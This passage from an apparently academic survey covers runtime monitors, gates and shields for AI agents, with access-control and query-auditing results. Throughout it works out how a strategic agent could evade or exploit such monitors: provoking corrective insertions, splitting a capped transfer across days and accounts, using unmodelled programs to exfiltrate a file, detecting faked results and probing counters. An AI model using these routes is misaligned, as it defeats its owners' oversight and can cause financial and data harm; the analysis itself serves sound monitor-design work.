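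Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. One rule that is neither lets a user collect any number of credentials, requires the user to finish by logging in, and forbids logging in as the system's administrator. It is not a safety property, because a trace that ends while the user is collecting credentials is invalid but can become valid if it continues. It is not a liveness property either, because no later action can make a trace valid after an administrator login.

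In another example, the rule requires any program that acts to perform an audit at some point. The monitor withholds every action until the audit, so an agent that never audits has no effect on the world. A cleverer agent would perform the audit first, when there is nothing to find. Every later action complies, since the rule as written requires only one audit.

Some reasonable policies are not renewal properties. Suppose a program that opens a resource must eventually close it, and there are two resources. The program opens both, then closes and reopens the first, closes and reopens the second, and keeps alternating forever. It eventually closes whatever it opens, so the infinite trace complies. But at least one resource is always open after the first action, so only the empty prefix complies. A monitor that waited for a compliant prefix would withhold this compliant program's actions forever.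 With a single resource, the program has to close it before opening it again, so an edit monitor can enforce the rule.

Monitors that edit actions can enforce slightly more than the renewal properties. If only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can stop reading the program's actions and emit that continuation itself, forever if necessary. Ligatti and colleagues characterize the enforceable properties exactly, including this case, which they think adds little.

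### Actions that cannot wait

Effective enforcement lets the agent attempt anything, but it requires actions that the monitor can withhold while the program runs as if they had happened. For some actions this is impossible. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses it and only then decide whether to send the message. Actions that depend on time pose a similar problem. If the monitor holds an order to buy shares at the current price for an hour, the price may have changed.

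The model also leaves out the results of actions. In the model, the program keeps attempting actions whatever happens to the earlier ones. This excludes even a program that reads a line of text and prints it, because it has nothing to print until the read returns. Most AI agents choose each action based on the results of earlier ones, such as the contents of a file or the output of a command. If a monitor withholds a command, the agent either waits or receives an invented result. An agent that suspects a result is invented can test it, for instance by writing to a file and checking with another tool whether the file has changed.

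*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) introduced mandatory results automata, which can monitor and transform both the actions a program requests and the results of those actions. A designer who uses this model can no longer leave open what the program learns when the monitor intervenes.

Later work also asked what remains enforceable when a monitor has full power over some actions and little or none over others. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what the monitor can do with them:

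| Type of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

Schneider's theorem applies when every action is suppressible, and the theorem about renewal properties applies when every action is controllable. Between these extremes, Khoury and Hallé show that a monitor can use the queue only if it can stop every action that leaves the trace temporarily invalid and put it back later.

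This shrinks the class of enforceable properties considerably. For a monitor to guarantee that a program releases a resource, every action between *acquire* and *release* must be controllable. Suppose an agent acquires a database lock and then attempts to send an email. If the monitor blocks the email, it may alter a compliant trace, since the agent might have been about to release the lock. If it lets the email through, it must first emit the withheld *acquire* to preserve the order, and the agent can then stop and keep the lock. This is the same dilemma as in the uniform system, and an agent that knows which actions the monitor cannot withhold can create it by attempting one of them after *acquire*.

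Khoury and Hallé also prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of properties it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe has the least control and can enforce only the policy that every execution satisfies.

### What happens to a trace that breaks the rule

Soundness and transparency leave open how a monitor should change input that breaks the rule. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, came across this gap while working through a later version of *Edit Automata*. That version repeats the apple market example and includes a theorem whose proof shows how to build an edit monitor for any given property. As an exercise, they tried to use the theorem to show that the monitor drawn in the example enforces the market policy. They could not, because the construction in the proof produces a different monitor.

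| Attempted actions | Output of the monitor in the drawing | Output of the monitor from the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| *pay(1), take(1)* | *take(1), pay(1)* | *pay(1), take(1)* |
| *take(1), pay(2), take(2)* | *warning* | nothing |
| *take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2)* | *warning, take(2), pay(2)* | nothing |
| *pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse* | *browse, warning* | nothing |

The monitors agree on the compliant trace in the top row, because the policy treats the two orders as equivalent. Their outputs on the other traces have little in common. The monitor from the recipe emits only the longest compliant prefix of what the program attempted. A customer who takes an apple and browses before paying has broken the rule in a way that no later action can repair, so this monitor never lets that customer buy anything again. The monitor in the drawing issues a warning and lets the customer start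 again. For the trace in the third row, Bielova and Massacci's own reading of the English description suggests another output, which includes both the warning and *browse*.

The formal policy is only a test that accepts or rejects whole traces, so it doesn't specify how to repair a bad one. Bielova and Massacci call the theory's only repair "amputation". They leave open how an owner can know that a hand-written monitor enforces the intended policy, and how to specify what it should do with violations. They begin to address the first problem with an algorithm that turns a policy, given as a finite automaton, into a monitor with the same states and a queue, but this monitor also amputates.

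Khoury and Hallé accept the objection and add that if the agreed equivalence lets a monitor drop any action, even a monitor that blocks everything counts as transparent. They propose that a practical suppression monitor should remove only the actions that violate the policy and preserve the valid behaviour around them. This requirement is sensible for the market, but it needs a definition of which action is at fault. In *take(1), browse*, the fault might be the customer's failure to pay, which is not an action.

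*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* addresses the problem of writing monitors by hand when policies are formulas in a logic that can describe the choices open to a program as well as single traces. For the safety fragment of this logic, the paper gives a procedure that turns any formula into a suppression monitor, and proves that the monitor enforces the formula.

The running example is a server that must not accept a second request before it has answered the first. One hand-written monitor drops every request it handles, and another drops only requests that arrive while an earlier one is still waiting. Both stop a faulty server from breaking the rule, but the first would also cripple a correct one. A strategic agent would also notice that, in this model, a monitor with no instruction for some action lets the action through and stays inactive from then on. The correctness proof covers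 the generated monitors, so the danger lies in incomplete hand-written ones.

### Provoking an insertion

The step rule for insertion suggests how an agent could use a monitor as a tool. This is an inference from the rule, and none of these papers proves a theorem about it.

Suppose γ(a, q) = (τ, q′), and the agent can bring the monitor to state q through permitted actions. If the agent then attempts action a, the monitor emits τ. The output complies with the policy, so the monitor remains sound. But if τ contains an action that the agent wants but isn't authorized to perform, the agent can get the monitor to emit it by attempting a violation.

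For example, suppose a monitor must roll back every software release that fails its tests. An agent wants to return to last month's version, but it may only publish new releases, not restore old ones. It therefore publishes a release that is certain to fail, and the monitor restores the old version. Khoury and Hallé describe a monitor that could be open to similar abuse. Its policy allows a program to write only to files it has opened, and if the program tries to write to an unopened file, the monitor inserts the missing *open*. If the monitor opens files with its own permissions, the program can gain access to files it could not have opened itself.

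The market monitor in the drawing is a smaller example. A customer who repeats *take(1), browse* gets a warning each time, without ever paying or receiving an apple. If a person has to respond to each warning, the customer can keep that person busy indefinitely.

The insertion monitors that Bauer and colleagues construct halt the program after inserting a repair, so an agent can provoke only one repair per run. An edit monitor that keeps the program running has no such limit. The owner can also limit abuse by restricting insertions to actions that the agent could have performed on its own authority.

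Unlike truncation monitors, edit monitors can interfere with one another when combined. Bauer and colleagues point out that an edit monitor placed after another can insert actions that violate the earlier one's policy. An agent that the earlier monitor blocks could then try to get the later monitor to insert the blocked action. This cannot happen if the monitors handle separate sets of actions.

Some of this literature considers hostile programs. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (2020) uses a special class of edit automata to keep networks of industrial controllers compliant with their specification even if an attacker has compromised them. Compliance limits the damage that a compromised controller can do, but an attacker might still benefit from the monitor's corrections, depending on which ones the designer chose.

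### Gates over irreversible actions

The queue is of little use for the actions that owners of AI agents worry about most, such as sending money. Nobody can reverse a payment once the agent has sent it, and the agent usually waits for the bank's reply before doing anything else. Ray therefore asks what a gate can enforce if it must decide on each action immediately and leave compliant traces unchanged.

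Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. It must not send anything after the user has revoked its access, and it must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day. To enforce the transfer limit, the gate keeps a daily counter for each recipient and allows a transfer only if the counter plus the new amount stays within the limit. The assistant also must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. To enforce this rule, the gate must detect whether a message contains personal data, which it can't do with a counter.

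The central theorem sets this difficulty aside by supposing that an oracle answers such questions correctly. Given the oracle, and a policy that at least one trace satisfies, a gate can enforce the policy if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- a register automaton of the kind the gate uses can recognise which finite traces are still free of an irreparable violation.

A register automaton is a finite automaton with added memory for data. Ray's version has a fixed number of slots for values such as names, and counters for keys such as recipients. If the owner allows the gate any computation, the second condition becomes that some algorithm with access to the oracle can recognise those traces.

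If the policy is a safety property, the gate can enforce it by running the automaton and blocking any action that would make a violation irreparable. Now suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x violates it, although every finite prefix of x also begins some compliant trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, at each step the gate has received the same input as it would have on a compliant trace, so it has to allow the action. It therefore allows the whole of x and fails to enforce the policy.

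The same dilemma arises here as in the uniform system, but for infinite traces and actions that carry data. Neither replacing actions nor deciding at random lets a gate avoid this dilemma. A gate that replaces an action while processing x also replaces it on a compliant trace. A randomised gate must allow each action of a compliant trace with probability one, so it also allows every action of x with probability one.

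Ray separates gates from edit monitors with the policy that every *pay* must eventually be followed by a *confirm*. An edit monitor can enforce this policy by holding each payment in its queue until a *confirm* arrives. A gate has no queue, so it must allow or block the payment immediately. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the compliant trace *pay, confirm*. If it allows the payment, the agent can carry on forever without confirming, and the gate cannot get the money back. Edit monitors can also enforce every policy that gates can, so gates enforce strictly less. This comparison assumes that the edit monitor can delay payments, which it could not do if the calls were truly irreversible.

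The policy is also easy for the edit monitor to enforce, because a single *confirm* settles all earlier payments. If each payment needed its own confirmation, matched by order number, an agent could always start a new payment before confirming the last. Like the program with two open resources, the agent might then comply in the long run but never reach a point where every payment so far was confirmed. An edit monitor that had to preserve the order of actions could not enforce that version either.

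An owner who has only a gate can choose a stricter policy that forbids *pay* without an earlier *confirm*. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it, but it will also block agents that would have paid first and confirmed afterwards. Under this policy, an agent that wants to make the payment has a reason to get a *confirm* on record.

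## Proofs about steering history until an outcome is permitted

Under the stricter payment rule, the gate blocks *pay* until a *confirm* is on record and allows it from then on. Such a gate can be sound at every step while the agent works towards the record it needs. The gate checks only the current history, so the owner has to examine every history the policy permits to find out whether the agent can succeed.

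### Policies that shrink and policies that unlock

A finite trace is a good prefix if at least one compliant trace begins with it. After a history h, the permitted actions are

Perm(h) = {a : h followed by a is a good prefix}.

A gate that enforces a safety property allows exactly the actions in Perm, the set of actions permitted after the history so far. An agent that steers history chooses some of its actions for their effect on Perm rather than for what they achieve directly.

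Under some policies, permissions only shrink, meaning that Perm(ha) is a subset of Perm(h) whenever a is permitted after h. "No Send after FileRead" is an example, since every action is permitted at the start and the first FileRead removes Send for good. If such a policy ever permits an action, it permits it at the start, so the owner only has to check the empty history. The order of actions still matters, because an agent can send first and read afterwards. If two programs share one monitor, either can read a file to block the other from sending.

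Other policies contain events that unlock actions. In one of Ray's examples, a user must log in before accessing anything. The automaton stores the name of the logged-in user and permits only requests made under that name, so it permits no access until someone logs in. Approvals unlock actions in the same way, and so does the start of a new day when the policy sets a daily allowance. For these policies, the owner learns very little from checking the empty history.

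### A cap of 100 and a transfer of 250

Ray's payment gate allows a transfer of v to recipient k on day w only if spent(k, w) + v ≤ c, where c is the cap. The counters spent(k, w) never go down, but each day starts a new counter at zero.

Suppose the cap is 100 and an agent wants to move 250 to one person. The gate blocks a single transfer of 250, but it allows this sequence:

| Transfer | Counter | Value afterwards |
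|---|---|---|
| 100 to account A on Monday | (A, Monday) | 100 |
| 100 to account A on Tuesday | (A, Tuesday) | 100 |
| 50 to account A on Wednesday | (A, Wednesday) | 50 |

After the first transfer, the agent may not send account A any more on Monday, but it may send up to 100 again on Tuesday. If the person also owns accounts B and C, the agent can send 100, 100 and 50 to the three accounts on Monday without waiting. With m accounts and d days, it can move up to 100 × m × d. Every prefix of these sequences complies with the policy, so a transparent gate has to allow them.

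The cap still limits how fast money can leave. An owner who checks the ledger every evening can intervene after losing 100 per account, though this gives less protection if the recipient can open accounts quickly. Ray's policy also needs a trusted component to date each transfer, because an agent that could set the date itself could move the whole 250 within a minute.

The owner can tighten the rule, but each version also blocks some lawful payments:

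| New rule | Effect on the agent's plan | Lawful payments it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per account, ever | The agent needs three accounts | 11 of 12 monthly rent payments of 90 |
| 100 per account in any 30 days | With one account, the agent finishes on day 61 | All but two of a cleaner's weekly payments of 40 in any 30 days |
| 100 per day across all accounts | The agent needs three days, however many accounts there are | One of two bills of 60 and 70 from different firms on the same day |
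| 100 per person per day | The agent needs three days | One of two invoices of 80 and 60 from the same firm on the same day |
| Less than 250 per person, ever | The plan fails | The rent from the third month onwards |

Only the last rule prevents the outcome. That rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one counter per person, provided the gate can identify each account's owner.

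No cleverer rule over the same actions can separate a lawful history from a steered one if both produce the same trace. A builder whose client pays in instalments, for example, might lawfully receive 100, 100 and 50 on three successive days. If steering produces the same payments and the same trace, the gate has to treat the two cases alike. The owner can separate them only by adding information to the trace, such as an invoice that a second person has checked, but the agent then has a reason to obtain a false invoice.

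### Can a subject ever obtain a right?

Some policies let the monitored parties change permissions directly. Schneider gives an automaton for access control whose state includes a set A of triples ⟨p, o, r⟩, each meaning that the principal p, a user or program, has the right r to the object o. The automaton permits an operation only if the matching triple is in A. It also permits some commands that change A. A principal with the right *cntrl* over an object may add or remove other principals' rights to it, and whoever creates an object receives *cntrl* over it.

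Suppose Alice has *cntrl* over the payroll file and gives Bob the same right while she is on leave. Bob then gives Eve the right to read the file, and Eve reads it. The automaton checks each step by looking up a triple, and every step complies. Before Alice gave Bob the right, she needed to know whether any sequence of permitted commands could then give Eve the right to read the file, but the automaton never computes this.

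Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm can answer such questions. In their model, an access matrix has a row for each subject, a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. A system also has a finite list of commands. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, performs a fixed series of operations, which can enter or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, the command "if *own* is in (owner, file), enter *read* into (friend, file)" lets an owner give a friend the right to read a file.

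Harrison and colleagues call a starting configuration unsafe for a right r if some sequence of commands enters r into a cell that did not contain it. (This sense of "safe" is separate from that in "safety property".) A command leaks r even if it deletes r again immediately, because a program needs only a moment to copy a file. An audit of the matrix between commands would miss such a leak. Since most systems exist to share things, almost every configuration is unsafe if all subjects are suspect. They therefore recommend deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a configuration is safe.

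They prove that no algorithm can answer it for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. The access matrix stores the machine's tape and state as follows:

- Each tape cell is a subject, and each subject has the right *own* over the next, which keeps the cells in order.
- If a cell holds the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself.
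- If the machine is in state q and is reading that cell, the subject also has a right called q over itself.
- The last subject has a right called *end* over itself.

Each instruction of the machine becomes one or two commands. Suppose the instruction for state q and symbol X is to write Y, change to state p and move left. The matching command checks that one subject owns the next, and that the second subject has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces q and X with Y and gives the first subject, on the left, the right p over itself. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject and moves *end* to it. At most one command applies at any point, so the system has to follow the machine step by step. The right named after the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine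 whether this happens.

Using a Turing machine that can simulate all others strengthens the result, because it gives one fixed protection system for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix.

Bounding the size of the system makes the question decidable but still hard. Without commands that create subjects or objects, it is PSPACE-complete. The question is also decidable if every command performs a single operation, but this restriction rules out even a command that creates a file and records its owner. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected an error in the original proof of how hard the single-operation case is. They also found a mistake in how the 1976 paper treated leaks of a right to one particular object, and proved that this narrower question is undecidable too.

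Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo about systems in which rights, subjects and objects can be added but never deleted. The question is still undecidable for these systems, even if each command tests for at most two rights, but it becomes decidable if each command tests for only one.

An owner may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers use restricted grammars that they can check.

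### Four rules with a fast test

The take-grant model is a restricted system of this kind. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Subjects can act, while objects such as files cannot. Four rules change the graph:

- **Take.** If x has the right *t* over y, x can copy any right that y has over z.
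- **Grant.** If x has the right *g* over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- **Create.** A subject can create a new vertex and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up rights that it has.

The rules allow more than they appear to. Suppose an agent has only *g* over Carol, so it can give her rights but not take hers, and Carol can read the payroll file. Adapting one of Snyder's examples, the agent can proceed as follows:

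1. The agent creates a mailbox over which it has *t* and *g*.
2. It grants Carol *g* over the mailbox.
3. Carol grants the mailbox the right to read the payroll file.
4. The agent takes that right from the mailbox.

The direction of the arrow between the agent and Carol therefore does not matter if Carol cooperates. In a graph that contains only subjects, p can obtain a right over q if and only if some subject s already has that right and p is connected to s by a path of arrows that each carry *t* or *g*, in either direction. For graphs that also contain objects, the theorem adds conditions on the stretches of the path that pass through them. An algorithm can check these conditions in time proportional to the number of vertices and arrows. Bishop points out that this holds even though subjects can create any number of new vertices.

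The theorem assumes that everyone cooperates, which suits an owner who worries that the agent may trick people. Snyder also analyses theft, in which nobody who originally held the right grants it to anyone. A thief steals a right by obtaining *t* over someone who has it. The victim may still take part. In one of Snyder's graphs, the theft requires the victim to first give the thief a right over something else, and he remarks that a thief could dupe the victim into this. He also calculates the smallest number of subjects who must act, so the owner can see how many the agent would have to persuade or compromise.

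An agent may not need the right to read a file to learn what it contains. Bishop adds rules for how information moves. If Carol can read the payroll file and write to a document that the agent can read, she can pass on the contents without changing anyone's rights. An owner who checks only whether the agent can obtain the right to read the file will miss this route.

The fast test works only for these four rules. An owner whose policy requires two managers to approve each grant has to analyse a different system, which may have no fast test.

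### Working backwards from the outcome

The access-matrix results describe what can happen if nobody intervenes beyond applying the rules. A gate can also refuse moves that the rules permit, so its owner can prevent a given outcome by choosing which moves to block. This is difficult because the gate usually controls the agent's moves but not those of other programs.

Consider again the nightly upload that takes everything in a shared folder outside the company. Suppose there is also a program that regularly copies a project folder into the shared folder. The confidential file can then be in one of five states:

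| State | Situation | Agent's moves, which the gate can block | Moves the gate cannot block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has not read the file | Read it (to 2) | None |
| 2 | The agent has the contents | Copy to the project folder (to 3) or the shared folder (to 4) | None |
| 3 | A copy is in the project folder | Delete the copy (to 2) | Folder synchronization (to 4) |
| 4 | A copy is in the shared folder | None | Nightly upload (to 5) |
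| 5 | The contents are outside | None | None |

The owner wants to keep the file out of state 5. A rule against copying confidential files to the shared folder would block the move from 2 to 4, but the agent could still copy the file to the project folder and wait.

To find the right rule, the owner computes the states from which the agent can reach the outcome whatever the gate does. Let L₀ contain only the outcome itself, and repeat

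Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ ∪ {s : a move that the gate cannot block leads from s into Lᵢ}

until nothing changes. For the confidential file, this gives

- L₀ = {5},
- L₁ = {4, 5}, because of the nightly upload,
- L₂ = {3, 4, 5}, because of the synchronization, and
- L₃ = L₂, because the gate can block every move out of states 1 and 2.

The gate should therefore let the agent read the file and block only the two copy commands. It will sometimes block an agent that would have deleted the project copy before the next synchronization, but it has no other way to guarantee that the outcome never occurs. If the gate could also block the synchronization program, state 3 would no longer be in the set and the agent could use the project folder freely.

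This calculation is a simple case of solving a safety game, in which one player tries to stay within a set of safe states forever. The states from which that player can succeed form its winning region, which standard algorithms find in time proportional to the number of states and moves. Working backwards is unnecessary when the gate controls the last step. In the transfer example, a gate that tracks payments per person can wait and refuse the payment that would bring the total to 250.

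### Shields

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) used safety games to automatically build hardware monitors called shields. A shield cannot halt the hardware, delay its output or insert extra steps, so it has to correct a bad output immediately. In one example, a traffic-light controller must never show green to both roads, must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must show red to both before switching from one road to the other. The shield replaces an output only when it would take the controller out of the winning region, the set of states from which the rules can still be kept whatever inputs arrive. It does this even if the output breaks no rule yet, because one step later the inputs may force a violation.

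Their shields also try to depart from the hardware's output for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to preserve the hardware's other behaviour. This makes sense if violations are rare faults, but a strategic agent could choose when to trigger the mode by deliberately committing a second violation during recovery. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that handles repeated violations without a fail-safe mode.

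*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. The owner supplies a safety specification and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The method combines them into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the opposing player chooses actions that must keep the specification satisfied. The resulting shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

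One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. The shield forbids the learner to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99, which is allowed. From 94 litres, the level would reach 100 before the shield could close the valve.

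Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with events so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Both results require the model to include everything the real environment can do, though the model may be crude. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve when the level is 93 could raise it to 102.

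The construction counts any event outside the model as a win for the shield, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. In the proof, a violation can occur only after the environment has done something the model excludes. A strategic agent can therefore look for events that the model excludes. In the file example, an owner who did not know about the synchronization program would compute the set {4, 5} and let the agent copy files to the project folder. An agent that had noticed the program could then get the file out without making a forbidden move. The danger is greatest when the agent understands its surroundings better than the person who wrote the model does.

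*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which the environment model is learned rather than written by a person. Learning the model could reveal programs that the owner overlooked. But if the data come from the agent's own activity, a strategic agent could influence the model by avoiding the moves that would expose a useful route.

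### Which policies an algorithm can analyse

The graph for the confidential file has five states, but a payment policy with a counter for every recipient and day has no fixed limit on its number of states. Ray asks when an algorithm can still analyse such a policy. He considers a basic check for someone writing rules, whether the policy ever forbids anything. It does exactly when some sequence of actions leads the policy's automaton into its bad state.

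If the automaton has two counters that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero, no algorithm can predict for every policy whether a gate enforcing it will ever have to block anything. The proof resembles the one from 1976. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so Ray builds a policy whose automaton executes one instruction of the machine each time the agent performs the action *tick*. The instruction to halt leads to the bad state, so the policy forbids something exactly when the machine halts. A gate can still enforce the policy easily, since it only has to execute one instruction per action.

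The question becomes decidable, and is in PSPACE, for a restricted class of policies. In these policies, counters never decrease, the automaton compares counters only with fixed numbers, and rules about different recipients or accounts are independent. The class includes spending caps, rate limits, requirements to log in before access, and the rule against sending after revocation.

Two facts make the analysis possible. With a cap of 100, all totals above 100 have the same consequences, so the algorithm can treat them as one value. Each recipient also has independent counters, so if the agent can exceed the cap for any recipient, it can do so in a sequence that involves only that recipient. The algorithm therefore needs to examine only one recipient, however many there are.

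The same independence prevents this analysis from detecting the transfer of 250. The agent's plan uses three counters and exceeds none of them. To detect it, the owner must check whether the total for one person can reach 250 while every cap holds. Ray's class does not allow questions about one rule that assume another rule still holds. An owner can use his result to show that a cap will sometimes block a payment, but not that the caps together prevent a large loss. For a fixed number of accounts and days, the owner could list all the combinations of totals and search them.

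### Two impossibility results about judging programs

Two papers from 2026 present broad impossibility theorems about controlling AI agents. Both mainly concern judging a program before it runs, so they are less relevant to monitors than their titles suggest.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads the programs an AI assistant writes and decides which may run. Every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. One example program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action, "opening the safe", only if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that no list of checkable rules can approve every harmless program without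 also approving some harmful ones.

A monitor can let the search run and block any attempt to open the safe, as with Hamlen and colleagues' rule about a disk's boot sector. This is consistent with Pérez-Acle's theorem that watching a program reveals every violation of a prohibition.

Pérez-Acle also considers the rules that a program's output must not depend on a secret and that a program must eventually answer every request. For either rule, no procedure can confirm all the violations or all the compliant programs. This agrees with the older results that truncation monitors can enforce neither rule.

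A time limit makes all the questions decidable, but an always-correct checker needs nearly the whole limit for some programs. This adds no work for a monitor, which already watches the program as it runs. Pérez-Acle says that his theorems describe the worst case and do not make gatekeeping hopeless. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases come from deliberate design rather than chance, which offers little reassurance when a strategic agent writes the programs.

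*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) studies an agent that can ask a computer to run any program. It starts with a dangerous program and counts every program that computes the same function as dangerous too. In its main construction, the agent first requests a harmless program p and requests a dangerous one only if p halts. Predicting whether the agent will be unsafe therefore requires predicting whether p will halt, which no algorithm can do in general.

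They also consider a filter that inspects each requested program and blocks the dangerous ones. No algorithm can recognise all programs that compute a given function, so no filter can perfectly separate dangerous programs from harmless ones. A filter that accepts only a short list of programs people have checked can still block every dangerous program, but it will also refuse many harmless ones.

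A gate on effects does not have to classify programs, as with David and colleagues' sandbox for new tools. This works only if the harm has to pass through the gate. In Franco and Gershenson's model, a program's danger lies in the function it computes. If the result itself is dangerous, such as a weapon design, the gate has to recognise it in whatever form the agent tries to send it out. With limits on memory and running time, safety in their model becomes decidable but is still PSPACE-complete, like the access-matrix question without creation.

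The claim that safety does not carry over from single agents to groups applies more directly to monitors. Suppose three agents each have their own gate, with its own counters and a cap of 100 per recipient per day. The agents can send 100, 100 and 50 to the same account in one day, and each gate will have enforced its policy correctly. A single gate with shared counters would block the second transfer.

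## Proofs about adversaries who learn from the monitor's reactions

Shared counters keep the three agents within one cap, but even when the gate enforces that cap correctly, they let each agent find out what the others have paid. Suppose another agent has already sent 30 to the account today. A second agent can find this out by proposing transfers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn. The gate allows 64, 4 and 2 and blocks the rest. The allowed transfers add up to 70, the room left under the cap of 100, so the second agent can infer that 30 had already been sent.

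An agent can learn from a monitor's responses whenever they depend on something the agent doesn't know. The simplest proofs about this come from database research, because a database monitor's whole purpose is to keep information from the party it monitors.

### A refusal that discloses three numbers

A statistical database holds private values, such as patients' ages, and answers questions about groups of people. A program called an auditor checks each question and either gives the true answer or refuses. The obvious rule is to refuse when the answer, combined with earlier answers, would let the user work out one person's private value.

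Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, present an example that he credits to Nissim. The database holds three real numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for their maximum, and the auditor refuses.

The user knows that the average is 5, so the maximum must be at least 5. If the maximum were 7, for example, the numbers could be 7, 6 and 2 in any order, or 7, 7 and 1, and an answer would not have revealed any of them. If the maximum is 5, all three numbers must be 5 to add up to 15. The auditor refuses only in this last case, so the refusal reveals all three numbers. A truthful answer would have revealed them too, so the auditor had no safe response left.

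Kenthapadi (2006) reports that attackers could use some earlier auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database. A simple attack using maximum queries shows how refusals can reveal so much. The attacker divides the people into groups of four, asks for the maximum of one group, and gets an answer of, say, 90. The attacker then asks for the maximum of the first three people. If the fourth person has the 90, the true answer is lower and would give that person away, so the auditor refuses, and the attacker learns the value from the refusal. Otherwise the auditor answers 90 again, and the attacker asks for the maximum of the first two. If all the values differ and each person in a group is equally likely to have the highest, the attacker learns one exact value in half of the groups, which exposes an eighth of the people in the database even though the auditor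 never gives an answer that its rule forbids.

### Refusals that the user could have predicted

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim identified this problem in 2005 and published the journal version of their paper, *Denials leak information*, in 2014. They propose making the auditor's decisions depend only on what the user already knows. An auditor is simulatable if some procedure can reproduce its decisions from the past queries, their answers and the new query, without access to the data. The user could run this procedure, so the user learns nothing new from a refusal.

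Let C be the set of databases consistent with the queries and answers so far. The obvious auditor answers the next query for some databases in C and refuses it for others, so a refusal lets the user discard part of C. A simulatable auditor makes the same decision for every database in C, so a refusal leaves C unchanged.

This makes the refusals harmless. To make the answers harmless as well, the auditor has to refuse a query if its answer would disclose a value for even one database in C. After answering 15 in Nissim's example, it has to refuse to give the maximum, whatever the three numbers are.

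For maximum queries, Shmatikov sets out a test for when answers disclose a value. Each person's value is at most the smallest answer among the queries that include that person. If exactly one person in a query has an upper bound equal to the answer, everyone else in the query must have a lower value, so that person's value is the answer. Suppose the database has answered that the maximum of d₁ and d₂ is 9. The test then gives these results for a simulatable auditor:

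| Next query | Answers that would disclose a value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of d₁ and d₃ | Every answer except 9 | Refuse |
| Maximum of d₁, d₂ and d₃ | Every answer above 9 | Refuse |
| Maximum of d₃ and d₄ | None | Answer |
| Maximum of d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ | None | Answer |

In the first row, an answer of 4 would mean that d₁ is at most 4, so d₂ must be 9. An answer of 12 would mean that d₃ is 12. Whether an answer causes a breach depends only on how it compares with the earlier answers, so the auditor needs to test only a finite number of possible answers. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim prove that a simulatable auditor can handle maximum queries under the classical definition of privacy, which counts a breach only when a user learns a value exactly.

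Under that definition, sums of unbounded real numbers are even easier to audit. If the database has answered d₁ + d₂ and d₂ + d₃, the auditor must refuse d₁ + d₃, because the user could solve the three equations for all three values. The decision depends only on which values each query includes, so the auditor doesn't need to consider the answers.

The classical definition, however, does not cover cases where a user learns a value almost exactly. In another of Nissim's examples, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor is supposed to stop users from narrowing any value down to about one unit. When it refuses to answer d₁ + d₂, the user infers that both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for d₂ + d₃, and the auditor answers 50, which would be harmless on its own. But d₂ can't be 99 or more if the sum is 50, so the user concludes that d₁ and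 d₂ are at most 1 and that d₃ is between 49 and 50.

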